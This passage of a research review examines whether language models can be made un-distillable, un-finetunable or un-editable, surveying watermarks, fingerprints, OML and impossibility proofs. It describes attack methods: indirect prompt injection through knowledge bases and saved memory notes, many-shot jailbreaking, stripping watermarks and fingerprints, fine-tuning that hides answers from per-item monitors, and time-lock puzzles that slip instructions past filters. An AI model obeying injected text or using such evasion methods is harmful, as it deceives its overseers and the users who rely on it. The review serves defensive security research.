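Here P is the attacker's set of prompts, M(p) is the model's answer to prompt p, and sim measures how closely that answer resembles a training record d. A record has leaked if at least one prompt in P produces an answer whose similarity to it exceeds the threshold τ. In an example from the NIST taxonomy, researchers gave models a single sentence from a New York Times article to continue and recovered the text in fragments.

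One lucky prompt is enough to leak a memorised record, such as somebody's phone number, whereas distillation needs a large collection of answers, none of which has to contain anything secret. A model could be vulnerable to either attack without being vulnerable to the other. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record, protects against the reconstruction of training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model. Query limits could hinder both attacks, but they are a restriction on access that a provider can apply to any model.

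Fine-tuning data can be poisoned in two ways. A customer may upload harmful examples to a provider's fine-tuning service to strip the refusals from their own version of the model, or an outsider may slip bad examples into a dataset that somebody else will use in good faith. In the second case, the owner has authorised the training, so a model that resisted only unauthorised training would learn from the bad examples too. To stop the attack, the model would have to learn from some examples in a dataset and reject others, which is a much stronger requirement than blocking people who have no permission to train.

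The two properties that concern weights are most useful against direct alteration. They don't stop an intruder who controls the machine from replacing the whole model, or from adding vectors to its activations without changing the weights.

The three properties might indirectly hamper people who write hostile prompts. According to the NIST taxonomy, model extraction is often a step towards stronger attacks, because knowing a model's weights and architecture makes it easier to attack. But attackers can already search for jailbreaks on open-weight models and try them on hosted ones, sometimes successfully. In Franco's tests, an uncensored open-weight model wrote the jailbreaks. Such models might become scarcer if new open-weight models resisted fine-tuning, though the existing ones would stay in circulation. An injected instruction could also lead an agent with the necessary tools to retrain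 or edit a model, but withholding those tools would be simpler than building a model that resists them.

Hill and colleagues make none of these arguments, and usually connect an attack to a property in a single sentence. They cite indirect injection as a reason for un-editable models because, they say, attackers increasingly work through knowledge bases. Read charitably, "un-editable" here includes the documents that an application consults. Controlling who can change those documents is worthwhile, but it is ordinary access control. The survey therefore does not establish that prompt-based attacks call for all three properties. Un-finetunable and un-editable models need a separate justification, based on what people do with weights. The case for un-distillable models is stronger, because people do copy models through prompts.

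### Where prompts and copying meet

An imitator's queries need not contain anything hostile. A request to solve a school maths problem and show the working looks the same whether it comes from a pupil, a teacher or a company collecting training data. Zhao and colleagues note that the imitator uses authorised access to the public interface. The provider objects to the later use of the answers, which happens on somebody else's computers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported such harvesting of their models' answers.

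A filter that examines one prompt at a time therefore has little to detect. Any evidence lies in the pattern across queries, such as their volume, their range of subjects or signs that many accounts are working together. Hill and colleagues propose watermarks and fingerprints that would make a model's outputs traceable. These might help a provider prove copying, but an attacker can still train a student model on traceable outputs.

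Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim to resist distillation means little without a description of the imitator. They propose a three-part threat model, (Q, D, P). Q is the number of queries the imitator can make, and D is the number of distinct prompts they have. The two limits are separate because good prompts are hard to produce in bulk. An imitator with 5,000 prompts and 20,000 queries could send each prompt four times and keep only the correct answers. Libon and colleagues set no limit on what the imitator does afterwards, including filtering the answers and training the student model, because the provider can't control it.

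P, the interface profile, covers what a customer can send, what the provider does to an answer before returning it, and what the customer receives. A provider may return token probabilities along with the text, or replace a model's reasoning trace with a summary. Some interfaces allow a response prefill, where the customer writes the opening words of the model's answer. A defence that works under one profile may fail if one part of the profile changes.

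Many providers have restricted access to token probabilities, and Anthropic dropped prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Removing prefill can hinder attempts to imitate a model, and it also takes away the most direct way to force the agreeable opening that some jailbreaks depend on.

### Teaching and editing through the context window

A prompt can have much of the effect of fine-tuning or editing while the weights stay fixed. Suppose a model has weights θ, and c is everything in its context apart from the user's question x. The model gives an answer y with probability p_θ(y | c, x). Fine-tuning and knowledge editing replace θ with new weights θ′, whereas a prompt only changes c. If an attacker finds a text c for which

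$$p_\theta(y \mid c, x) \approx p_{\theta'}(y \mid x),$$

then the original model, with that text in its context, answers roughly as the altered model would without it.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt contains six film reviews, with the favourable ones labelled "blue" and the unfavourable ones "green", a capable model will usually label a seventh correctly, though nobody has trained it to use those labels. Few-shot attacks exploit this ability. Verma and colleagues' taxonomy also includes many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

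A model that is impossible to fine-tune could therefore still learn unwanted behaviour from its context. Unlike a fine-tuner, the attacker must fit the examples in the context window, include them each time the model is used, and expose them to the provider if the model is hosted.

In-context editing changes a fact in the same way. If a document in the context reports that a company has moved its headquarters to Lyon, the model will normally answer "Lyon", even if its weights store a different city. Many applications depend on this. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the context so that the model can answer from current or private information. Verma and colleagues distinguish knowledge stored in the weights from knowledge held in outside sources. An attacker who can write to those sources can change the model's answers without changing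 its weights. The NIST taxonomy describes an attack called Phantom, in which a single poisoned document in an application's knowledge base was enough to manipulate the model's output.

Injected text can bias a model's answers on topics the text doesn't mention. Greshake and colleagues injected biographies of people with either conservative or liberal views into Bing Chat's context, and instructed it to give answers that such people would agree with. Bing Chat slanted its answers on other political topics, and often kept doing so throughout the conversation.

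An in-context change normally disappears when the conversation ends, but an application with long-term memory can bring it back. Greshake and colleagues tested this with an assistant that could save notes, using an injected instruction that made it save part of the attack. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the previous conversation, and then it resumed the planted behaviour. Once someone finds the note, the operator can delete it, which is much simpler than repairing a model with altered weights.

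Developers could not extend un-editability to the context window without making the models much less useful. An assistant that accepted no new facts from what it reads could not tell its user that this morning's e-mail had moved a meeting to three o'clock. A useful assistant has to believe that e-mail and disbelieve a forged one, so it needs reliable information about who sent each message.

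## The case for building resistance into the model

Prompt-based attacks alone do not justify un-finetunable and un-editable models, but supporters of such models also consider what else people can do with a model once its developer has lost control of the weights or the outputs. The call for papers for NeurIPS's *Lock-LLM* (2025) workshop asked for ways to make models "inherently resistant to exploitation while maintaining their beneficial capabilities" and set five goals.

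| Goal | What it should prevent | Methods the organisers invited |
|---|---|---|
| Un-distillable | Copying a model through its outputs | Watermarks, noise or other changes to the outputs, system-level controls |
| Un-finetunable | Malicious changes to the weights through training | Blocking gradients, components that gradient descent cannot train, limits on fine-tuning in some domains |
| Un-compressible | Shrinking a model without permission | Making a compressed copy perform badly, or identifying it afterwards |
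| Un-editable | Tampering with stored facts, planting misinformation | Detecting edits, tamper-resistant behaviour |
| Un-usable | Untraceable use, false claims of ownership | Watermarks, fingerprints, verification |

People compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) or by deleting some weights (pruning), usually so it can run on cheaper hardware. The category name "Un-usable" is misleading because its methods mostly establish who owns a model and who is running it. They also address hosts that advertise one model and serve another.

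The organisers presented these goals as research topics, not achievements, and invited papers on theoretical limits. Hill and colleagues end their survey with much the same agenda, calling for new architectures, formal verification of a model's behaviour and safer fine-tuning methods to make models "secure by design".

### From lost control to built-in resistance

The filters and account bans around a hosted model run in the provider's software, so anyone who downloads or steals the weights can run the model without them. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) add in *OML* that an owner who publishes weights can no longer enforce safety rules or charge for use. Only safeguards inside the weights remain when the model is copied. This is the strongest part of the argument, but it shows only that built-in resistance would be valuable, not that anyone can build it.

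Hill and colleagues also call built-in defences essential because attacks transfer between models, so a company that patches only its own product leaves the others exposed. This argument is weaker, because the three models in Franco's tests failed so differently. An attack on a built-in defence might also transfer if many developers adopted that defence.

Another complaint is that patching is reactive, since developers repair a weakness only after somebody has found it. The problem is worse with published weights, because a developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the flawed one. But being unable to recall weights also makes a built-in defence harder to get right, because it has to withstand every attack invented later, whereas a provider can keep updating the filter on a hosted model.

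Copying a model can remove its safeguards as well as take its commercial value. The imitator chooses which answers to train on. If a student model is trained on a teacher's solutions to programming problems, it learns the skill from data that contains few refusals, and the teacher's filters stay on the provider's machines. The workshop's organisers listed both the bypassing of safety training and the theft of intellectual property as dangers of unauthorised distillation, fine-tuning, compression and editing.

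### Four strengths of claim

The prefix "un-" can mean very different things. Let A be what an attacker must spend to get the forbidden result from a protected model, such as a copy or a version without refusals. Let S be the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, and B the cost of the attacker's cheapest alternative, which might be to use a different open-weight model.

| Strength of claim | Condition | What it means for the attacker |
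|---|---|---|
| Impossible | No finite A is enough | No amount of money or skill will succeed |
| Dearer than training afresh | A > S | Having the protected model saves them nothing |
| Dearer than the next-best option | A > B | They do better to go elsewhere |
| Traceable afterwards | None | They can succeed, but may leave evidence |

Training from scratch is one of the alternatives, so B is never larger than S. Suppose a comparable model costs $50 million to train, and an attacker could adapt another open-weight model for $20,000. A defence that raises the cost of retraining the protected model to $100,000 makes retraining more expensive than the next-best option, but still far cheaper than training from scratch.

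Whether A exceeds B also depends on other people's models. As free models improve, B falls, so a defence can pass the test without getting any better. Passing this way may satisfy a company protecting its investment, but it does little for public safety, because the attacker gets the same dangerous help from another model.

Tracing can deter an attack without raising A. If the owner can prove the misuse with probability q and then impose a penalty F, the expected cost of the attack becomes A + qF. That might be too expensive for a large company with customers and assets to lose, but F is roughly zero for an anonymous attacker whom no court can reach.

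Supporters of gradient blocking and untrainable components hope to make retraining a model cost as much as training a new one from scratch. Changing a model's outputs to spoil distillation, or making compressed copies perform badly, is a more modest attempt to get attackers to choose another target. Edit detectors, watermarks and fingerprints only provide evidence. The workshop's organisers and Hill and colleagues both put watermarks first among the methods for un-distillable models, so they apply the term to methods that can trace distillation but not prevent it.

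### What watermarks and fingerprints can trace

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, describe a well-known scheme that uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step. The software makes green tokens slightly more probable. Someone who knows the rule can then count the green tokens in a passage and compute

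$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}},$$

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. If γ is one half, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A passage with 130 has a z of 4.2, which would arise by chance about once in 90,000 passages.

Claude now has a text watermark of a different design. It uses a key and the few preceding words, instead of a random number, to choose between suitable words. Anthropic introduced it to comply with the European Union's AI Act, according to the company's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Detection shows only that Claude was probably involved in a text. The mark does not identify the customer, and a complete rewrite removes it. Most people cannot test for it, as Stellman points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them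 (Yet)* (2026).

Watermarks can help detect distillation because a student model can inherit the watermark's pattern from its training text, a property researchers call radioactivity. *TextSeal* (2026) presents a watermark designed partly to expose distillation. In its experiments, all three schemes compared left a detectable bias in the student. To test for this bias, the researchers ran the student on its training examples and recorded its top prediction for each token. An investigator can do this with an open-weight student, but rarely with a rival's hosted model.

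Pan and colleagues tested whether an imitator could remove an inherited watermark. They trained a small Llama model, the student, on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a teacher with a SynthID-Text watermark, the type Claude's is based on. When the watermark depended on one preceding token, 10,000 tokens of the student's output gave a p-value of about 7 in 100 billion, which is overwhelming evidence of copying. They then estimated the watermark's pattern and cancelled it as the student generated text. The p-value rose to 0.15, too high to support an accusation, and the student did about as well on benchmarks as one that kept the watermark.

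When the watermark depended on two preceding tokens, it was not detectable in million-token samples of the student's output, even without an attack. Claude's watermark depends on "a few" preceding words, so a model trained to imitate Claude may show little trace of it. A much larger training set might change that, since Pan and colleagues found that students inherit the pattern most strongly after common phrases.

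Some imitators train a student model on its own answers, using a stronger model to grade them, rather than on the stronger model's text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, found a way to mark the grades so that students trained on them can be detected. The grader covertly raises or lowers an adequate answer's score by 5 per cent of the scale, depending on whether the answer shows certain habits, such as one of two standard ways of organising a program. Over many rounds of training, the student acquires these habits. In the two settings where Li and colleagues calibrated a detector, it identified all eight marked students and flagged none of 40 unrelated models, but the marking did not prevent any of the eight from learning from the grader.

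An owner can fingerprint a model by fine-tuning it, before releasing the weights, to give particular answers to secret questions. For example, it might always begin its reply to a certain question about picnics with "chutney". The owner can later put these questions to a service suspected of running the model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) inserted 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs into a Llama model with 8 billion weights without appreciably lowering its benchmark scores. Owners need many pairs because each check may reveal a question, which the host can then block. But a few pairs are enough for one accusation. By the researchers' formula, at the settings they used, a model without the fingerprint would match all of 20 pairs less than once in 50 million trials.

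That calculation covers false accusations, not evasion by a guilty host. Many fingerprints survive ordinary fine-tuning, but a host who knows how fingerprinting works can evade more of them. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, gave the attacker the weights and the method, but not the secret pairs. Their attacks exploited features such as the model's unusual confidence in its planted answers. Every check failed to identify the model for eight of the ten fingerprinting schemes, including the one with 24,576 pairs, and 94 and 65 per cent of checks failed for the other two. The models remained nearly as useful to ordinary customers.

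### OML: local use with the owner's permission

Cheng and colleagues presented a more ambitious idea at the workshop, called OML for "open-access, monetisable and loyal". People would run a model on their own machines, but its owner would still approve and charge for every use. "Loyal" means that the model works properly only after the owner has authorised the request. A hospital, for instance, could analyse patient records without sending them to an AI company, and the developer would still earn a fee each time.

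For each input x, the user sends the owner h(x), a cryptographic stand-in for the input. If the owner approves, they use a secret key k to compute a permission token, pₓ = σ(h(x), k), and send it back. The protected model M′ should then satisfy

$$d\big(M'(x,p_x),\,M(x)\big) \le \varepsilon_u \qquad\text{and}\qquad d\big(M'(x,p),\,M(x)\big) > \varepsilon_r \ \text{ for any invalid } p.$$

Here M is the original model, d measures the difference between two answers, and εᵣ is larger than εᵤ. The user gets nearly the original answer with the right token and a clearly worse one with a wrong token.

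Anyone with the model's files could delete an ordinary permission check placed in front of it. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to entangle the check with the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it takes as much work as retraining from scratch. Of the four strengths, they are aiming for "dearer than training afresh".

They also prove that nobody can reach "impossible". An attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers can learn to reproduce the model from those answers alone. For a more realistic attacker, the number of answers that suffices to learn the model to within an average squared error of ε, with probability 1 − δ, is

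$$N \ge C\,\frac{d_{\mathcal H} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where d_ℋ measures the complexity of the class of models and C is a constant. Cheng and colleagues conclude that owners must keep the number of authorised answers below a limit of this form. But the formula gives a number that is enough for the attacker, and a clever one may need far fewer, so staying under the limit doesn't guarantee safety.

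Under a third, more encouraging theorem, a secure version of OML exists if a powerful form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation is available for the model. Cheng and colleagues present this as a theoretical result, and their practical options all have serious drawbacks. Conventional obfuscation adds almost no computation but has no proven security. Trusted hardware can decrypt the model inside a protected part of a chip, but the owner has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The researchers call this unsuitable for large models because no graphics chips with the feature are on sale, although their reference list includes a 2023 Nvidia post about confidential computing on its H100 chips. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, has the best guarantees but often multiplies computing time by between 1,000 and 100,000. A two-second answer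 would then take between half an hour and more than two days. In this design the owner also decrypts each answer, which undercuts the privacy of running the model locally.

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues tested, uses fingerprints instead. Hosts sign a licence, put down a deposit and promise to report all usage. Inspectors then send secret questions to public services that run the model, and a host forfeits its deposit if it gives a fingerprint answer with no matching usage report. If a host conceals a share α of its usage, the probability that inspectors will catch it in n independent checks is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. For a host that conceals a tenth of its usage, 50 checks give a probability of 99.5 per cent.

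The formula assumes that hosts cannot recognise or suppress the fingerprints, an assumption that the later attacks broke. Four of OML's researchers worked on those attacks. Inspectors also cannot query a model that somebody runs in private. In *OML*, his slides for the project, Cheng (2025) acknowledges that OML 1.0 gives up loyalty and that owners cannot revoke a host's access. OML began as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up with a commercial interest in the idea. Its theory clearly sets out what an owner-controlled model would require, but the system its researchers tested at best makes misuse traceable, and it does not stop hosts from fine-tuning the model.

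### AlignDP: privacy for usage records

*AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) claims much more: a method that makes models un-distillable, un-finetunable and un-editable "by mechanism". The method itself protects records of how people use a model. It divides the values in each field into rare and common. It withholds individual figures for the rare values, because an unusual entry could identify somebody. It adds random errors to the common values before anyone sees the data, then corrects for the average effect of those errors when estimating totals.

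The second technique is a form of local differential privacy. If the method flips each bit of an entry with probability p, Gaikwad gives the privacy loss as

$$\epsilon = \log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

His setting of p = 0.25 gives an ε of about 1.1, so any report is at most three times as likely under one true value as under another. An observer learns much more about the whole group than about any one person.

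Gaikwad tested the method on artificial data for 1,000 users, with 20 possible values in each of ten fields. After 100 queries, a simulated attacker still could not detect the rare values, but its estimates put the common values in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.99 with the truth.

The proof for rare values gives a weaker guarantee than the simulation suggests. For a value with frequency μ below the rarity threshold α, Gaikwad bounds the chance of distinguishing it from other rare values by exp(−2n(α − μ)²), where n is the number of samples. In his example, α is 0.01, μ is 0.0025 and n is 1,000, which makes the bound 0.89, so the proof allows an attacker to succeed up to 89 per cent of the time. He reports that another formula, which gives about 0.0006 here, fits the simulation better, but he does not prove it.

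Gaikwad did not train, copy, fine-tune or edit a language model, and he connects the method to each of the workshop's goals in a few sentences. He argues that distillation fails because the collected data are noisy or missing, and that fine-tuning fails because it needs accurate labels. But neither attacker needs the data that AlignDP protects, because an imitator trains on the model's answers, not its usage records, and someone with downloaded weights can supply their own accurate labels. Applying the same noise to the answers would also affect paying customers. Gaikwad notes that the method is difficult to extend to whole sequences of text because it treats each token separately. A more plausible use for AlignDP is publishing statistics about a service without exposing its most identifiable users.

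## The case that the goals cannot be met as stated

Cheng and colleagues' impossibility proof concerned an attacker with unlimited resources. Other researchers doubt that the goals can be met even against attackers with ordinary resources. Some argue from what people can do with a file on their own computer, and others have proved theorems about particular interfaces and filters.

### Anyone with the weights can change them

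In the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the problem of making models un-finetunable with that of resisting adversarial examples, such as images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. They argue from the field's record and report no new experiments. Researchers have spent a decade trying to build classifiers that resist these alterations, usually under a strict limit on how much the attacker may change each pixel, and the problem is still largely unsolved. Those attackers can change only the input, whereas someone attacking an un-finetunable model can also change the model, and no agreed limit applies to either.

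The larger set of possible attacks makes a defence hard to test. A tester attacking an un-finetunable model follows the gradient through the space of possible weights, which often has a thousand times as many dimensions as the space of images searched in an attack on an image classifier. The tester also has to choose a learning rate, a dataset and other training settings, and an attack may fail only because those choices were poor. Testers can therefore report only how much effort the easiest attack they found required, and a better attack may require far less.

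Taken literally, Rando and colleagues write, "it's impossible to make a model unfinetunable", because whoever has the weights can edit them. An attacker could overwrite every weight with a random number, but the result would be useless. The important question is whether edits can teach the model something new without harming its utility, and both are hard to measure. The condition about utility may also make defences look more effective than they are. Rando and colleagues also point out that attackers don't need to preserve a model's general abilities if they get the harmful information they want. For example, a fraudster who wants phishing e-mails can still use a retrained model that has lost the ability to write poetry.

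They also argue that it is hard even to define what a language model must never produce, because people can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. This is their reply to the view that language models are in one respect easier to defend than image classifiers, since a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, while a classifier must label every picture correctly. They advise researchers who want scientific progress to work on narrower problems with exact definitions.

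### The retraining bound

An attacker who finds a model's protection too expensive to break can ignore the model. With A, B and S as before (the costs of breaking the protection, of the cheapest alternative and of training afresh), the attacker pays

$$C = \min(A, B) \le B \le S.$$

This retraining bound means that no protection can make a capability more expensive than building it another way. Suppose that removing the refusals from an unprotected model costs $500, and that adapting a rival open-weight model costs $20,000. The best possible defence then adds $19,500 to the attacker's cost, and raising A from $100,000 to $100 million does not increase that amount.

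Protecting a model cannot raise the cost of copying it above the cost of training it, because an attacker could train a similar model instead. The developer has already paid about that much, so the sum is not beyond everyone's means. Encryption has no such limit. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it but adds little work for the owner, so the owner can choose a key too long for anyone to guess.

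Researchers who design defences mostly accept the bound and build it into their threat models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) assumes an attacker who will not spend a large share of the original training cost, since they could then train a model without safeguards. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) also excludes anyone who can afford to train from scratch, and leaves them to government controls on computing power. It distinguishes two standards. Let f(Mₜ) measure how harmful the model is after t steps of hostile training, and let φ be the most harm the defender will accept. Strong resistance requires

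$$f(M_t) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t,$$

while weak resistance requires this only up to some number of steps that the attacker cannot afford to exceed.

Strong resistance cannot hold against every attacker who has the weights. Such an attacker can change both the weights and the architecture, so they can reset the whole network and train it from scratch. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests cryptographic locks that block unauthorised changes, but an attacker can still discard the locked weights.

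The bound applies only if the attacker can get the same thing elsewhere, which is not always possible. A saboteur who wants to plant a false claim in a model that people already trust gains little from building a different one. An attacker also cannot rebuild a model's memory of private records without having those records. General abilities can be obtained elsewhere, but S may be tens of millions of dollars, and B may be nearly as high if no free model is nearly as capable. In that case, the bound still allows a defence that excludes nearly everyone except large companies and governments.

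### Copying a model to get round its protection

Resistance to fine-tuning and editing also depends on resistance to distillation. If a model's weights perfectly resist fine-tuning but the model still answers questions, an attacker can collect the answers, train an ordinary network on them and fine-tune that network instead. If the copy costs D and fine-tuning an ordinary network costs F, the attacker never has to spend more than D + F. The same attack works against weights that cannot be edited, with the cost of an edit in place of F. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of image generators, excludes this attack from its threat model because, in principle, no defence in the weights can withstand it.

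Publishing the weights makes copying easier. The attacker runs the model on their own hardware, where they can read its full probabilities and no provider can limit queries, summarise the reasoning or close accounts. A developer who publishes an un-finetunable model would therefore also need to make it un-distillable without any of these controls.

Un-editable weights depend more directly on resistance to fine-tuning. Someone who cannot make a targeted edit can still insert a false claim by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred sentences that repeat it.

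Copying has limits too, because a student learns only from what its teacher writes. If a model knows something dangerous but always refuses to discuss it, the student won't learn it from the model's answers. The attacker gets a capable network that is easy to train, but must find the dangerous material elsewhere or jailbreak the teacher first. The copy may also be worse than the original. D is low mainly when the attacker wants a narrow ability or starts from a student that is already good. But if a good student is freely available, the attacker could often fine-tune it directly instead. Copying is most useful when the protected model is much better than any freely available one.

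### What a hosted model's outputs reveal

A provider that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own machines, but customers can sometimes work out part of them. In the last step of a language model, a matrix W turns a vector of h numbers into one score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z(p) = W\,g(p),$$

where g(p) is the vector that the earlier layers compute for the prompt p. In Llama 7B, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000. Because h is so much smaller, the score vectors for all possible prompts lie in a space of only h dimensions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, collected the scores for more than h random prompts in a matrix Q. The number of independent vectors in Q reveals h, and a standard factorisation, Q = UΣVᵀ, gives

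$$U\Sigma = W\,G,$$

which is the model's last layer, multiplied by an unknown h by h matrix G.

OpenAI did not return all the scores, but at the time it did return the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower a token's score. Carlini and colleagues used these two features to reconstruct the scores. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of its ada model for $4 and babbage's for $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they recovered only the hidden dimension, h, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

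This falls far short of stealing a model. The layer holds about 2 per cent of the weights in Llama 7B, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. Zhao and colleagues also consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The result matters more as a warning about interfaces, because a setting offered for customers' convenience had exposed exact weights that the provider meant to keep secret.

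An imitator usually needs a model's behaviour, not its exact weights. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, proved that this kind of copying can be efficient under certain conditions. Imagine a table with a row for every opening text u and a column for every continuation v followed by a token w. Each cell contains

$$\log M(w \mid u,v) \;-\; \frac{1}{l}\sum_{w'} \log M(w' \mid u,v),$$

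the token's log-probability minus the average over the vocabulary. The model has logit rank d if every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. For a model that comes close to this, their algorithm learns an approximate copy, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with d, the vocabulary and the length of the text.

The proof requires the approximation error to shrink quickly as d grows, in proportion to a large power of 1/d. When Golowich and colleagues measured a small open model, OLMo2-1B, the exponent was only about 0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a thousandfold increase in d. The algorithm also needs the scores of every possible next token, which many providers no longer return. Learning from text alone can be far harder. According to *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), even simple models of this type can encode a noisy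 pattern that, on a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient program can learn from samples.

These theorems do not prove that an imitator can copy every model from the text the model produces. But a provider can hardly hide its model's abilities by adding noise to its answers, because customers need answers they can follow.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, turn that point into a general argument against defences that alter individual answers. Leaving steps out of a proof makes it worse for a mathematician as well as for an imitator, but if the steps stay in, the imitator can reconstruct reasoning good enough to learn from. The reconstruction need not be faithful to the original, because reinforcement learning can later make the imitator's model more reliable.

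Javaheri and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning trace. A weak model expanded the summaries into full-length reasoning. After reinforcement learning, students trained on these expansions did about as well as students trained on the real traces. The students had at most 3 billion weights and the tasks were all mathematical, so the experiments do not show what would happen with a frontier model. Javaheri and colleagues accept one exception, which is that a provider can refuse a whole subject, such as cybersecurity, if the protection is worth the loss to customers. They expect more from checks on batches of related queries, although imitators can make such batches hard to assemble by spreading their queries over many accounts.

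Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, express the conflict mathematically. Let v(x, y) be how much the answer y to the prompt x would help a student. The provider changes its model from π_ref to π_rel, but only by a limited amount, so that customers still get good answers. The imitator then gives some answers more weight than others in training, also within a limit. The best response of each side to the other has the form

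$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-\lambda v}, \qquad \pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}\, e^{\eta v},$$

where π_eff is the mixture of answers that the student in effect learns from, and λ and η depend on the two limits. The provider makes instructive answers rarer, and the imitator gives the remaining ones more weight. If both sides judge usefulness alike, the student learns from a mixture proportional to π_ref e^{(η−λ)v}. When η equals λ, the defence cancels out, although the imitator may have to buy more answers to find enough good ones. In their experiments with leading defences, selective imitators got roughly 50 per cent higher accuracy from their students than imitators who trained on everything equally.

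Some evidence counts against this case. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that alters the teacher's scores while largely preserving its accuracy. In one test on school mathematics, the defence lowered a student's accuracy by about 12 per cent. The students learned from both those scores and the dataset's correct answers, so the test provides little evidence of how well the defence would work against an imitator who trains only on the teacher's text.

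### Checking examples one at a time

A provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's training examples and, later, the customised model's answers. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that inspecting each item separately is not enough if two assumptions hold. The provider must allow harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to classify a threatening message, and the model must have several natural ways of giving the same harmless answer. An attacker can then train the model to convey hidden information through its choice of wording, while every training example and every later answer looks innocent by itself.

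They tested two versions of this attack on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using multiple-choice questions that the model should have refused. The fine-tuned GPT-4o got 98 per cent right on a set of 61 questions and 100 per cent on a set of 39. The researchers then added a monitor for policy violations and another for suspicious answers. One version of the attack still scored 97 and 100 per cent.

Davies and colleagues do not consider this the most practical attack. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits, so extracting a long document would take many queries. They did not test free-form answers. The result covers only checks that examine each item on its own. A provider could look for patterns across a whole dataset, but the researchers found that the model could also learn to use up to nine wordings for each option with little loss, which would make such patterns harder to detect.

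### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove limits on filters for prompts and answers. Its main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computing to open. A hostile user hides an instruction in such a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle and obey the instruction, but a filter that runs faster and uses less computing cannot open it or distinguish it from an innocent prompt.

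The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot inspect its weights. It also concerns a model built for the proof, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. They go too far when they conclude that filtering without access to a model's internals is "in principle, impossible". They proved only that some models defeat every such filter, and those may not include ordinary commercial models. A similar weakness can still arise in commercial models. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not read Base64, so it would have made a poor filter for GPT-4, which could.

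Another theorem covers filters on answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the harmful answers from the original model's answers. This definition is constructed for the proof, and nobody in the set-up can consult it directly. Such a definition might fit a business plan whose damage appears only years later, but not a plain request for a stolen password.

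Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the model, which supports Hill and colleagues' call for built-in defences. But internal safeguards will not necessarily work just because external filters can fail.

### Security relative to a budget

Defenders can reply that practical security always depends on the attacker's resources. A safe is good enough if opening it takes longer than the burglar has. On this view, a model counts as un-finetunable if it achieves weak resistance and overcoming that resistance takes more resources than its likely attackers have.

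This reply answers the literal objection that anyone can edit the weights. It also makes the retraining bound less discouraging, because a defence that costs $100,000 to break would stop most individuals if the alternatives cost millions. It does not answer Rando and colleagues' doubts about measurement, because a guarantee needs a minimum cost for every possible attack, and experiments measure only the cost of the attacks that somebody tried. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) warns that resistance at one training budget is not evidence of resistance at a larger one.

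Theory does not yet guarantee a minimum level of resistance to further training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of methods for slowing training. Deleting the dangerous knowledge does not guarantee resistance either. According to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), weights that contain no information about a harmful dataset may still let an attacker learn it quickly, because related knowledge remains.

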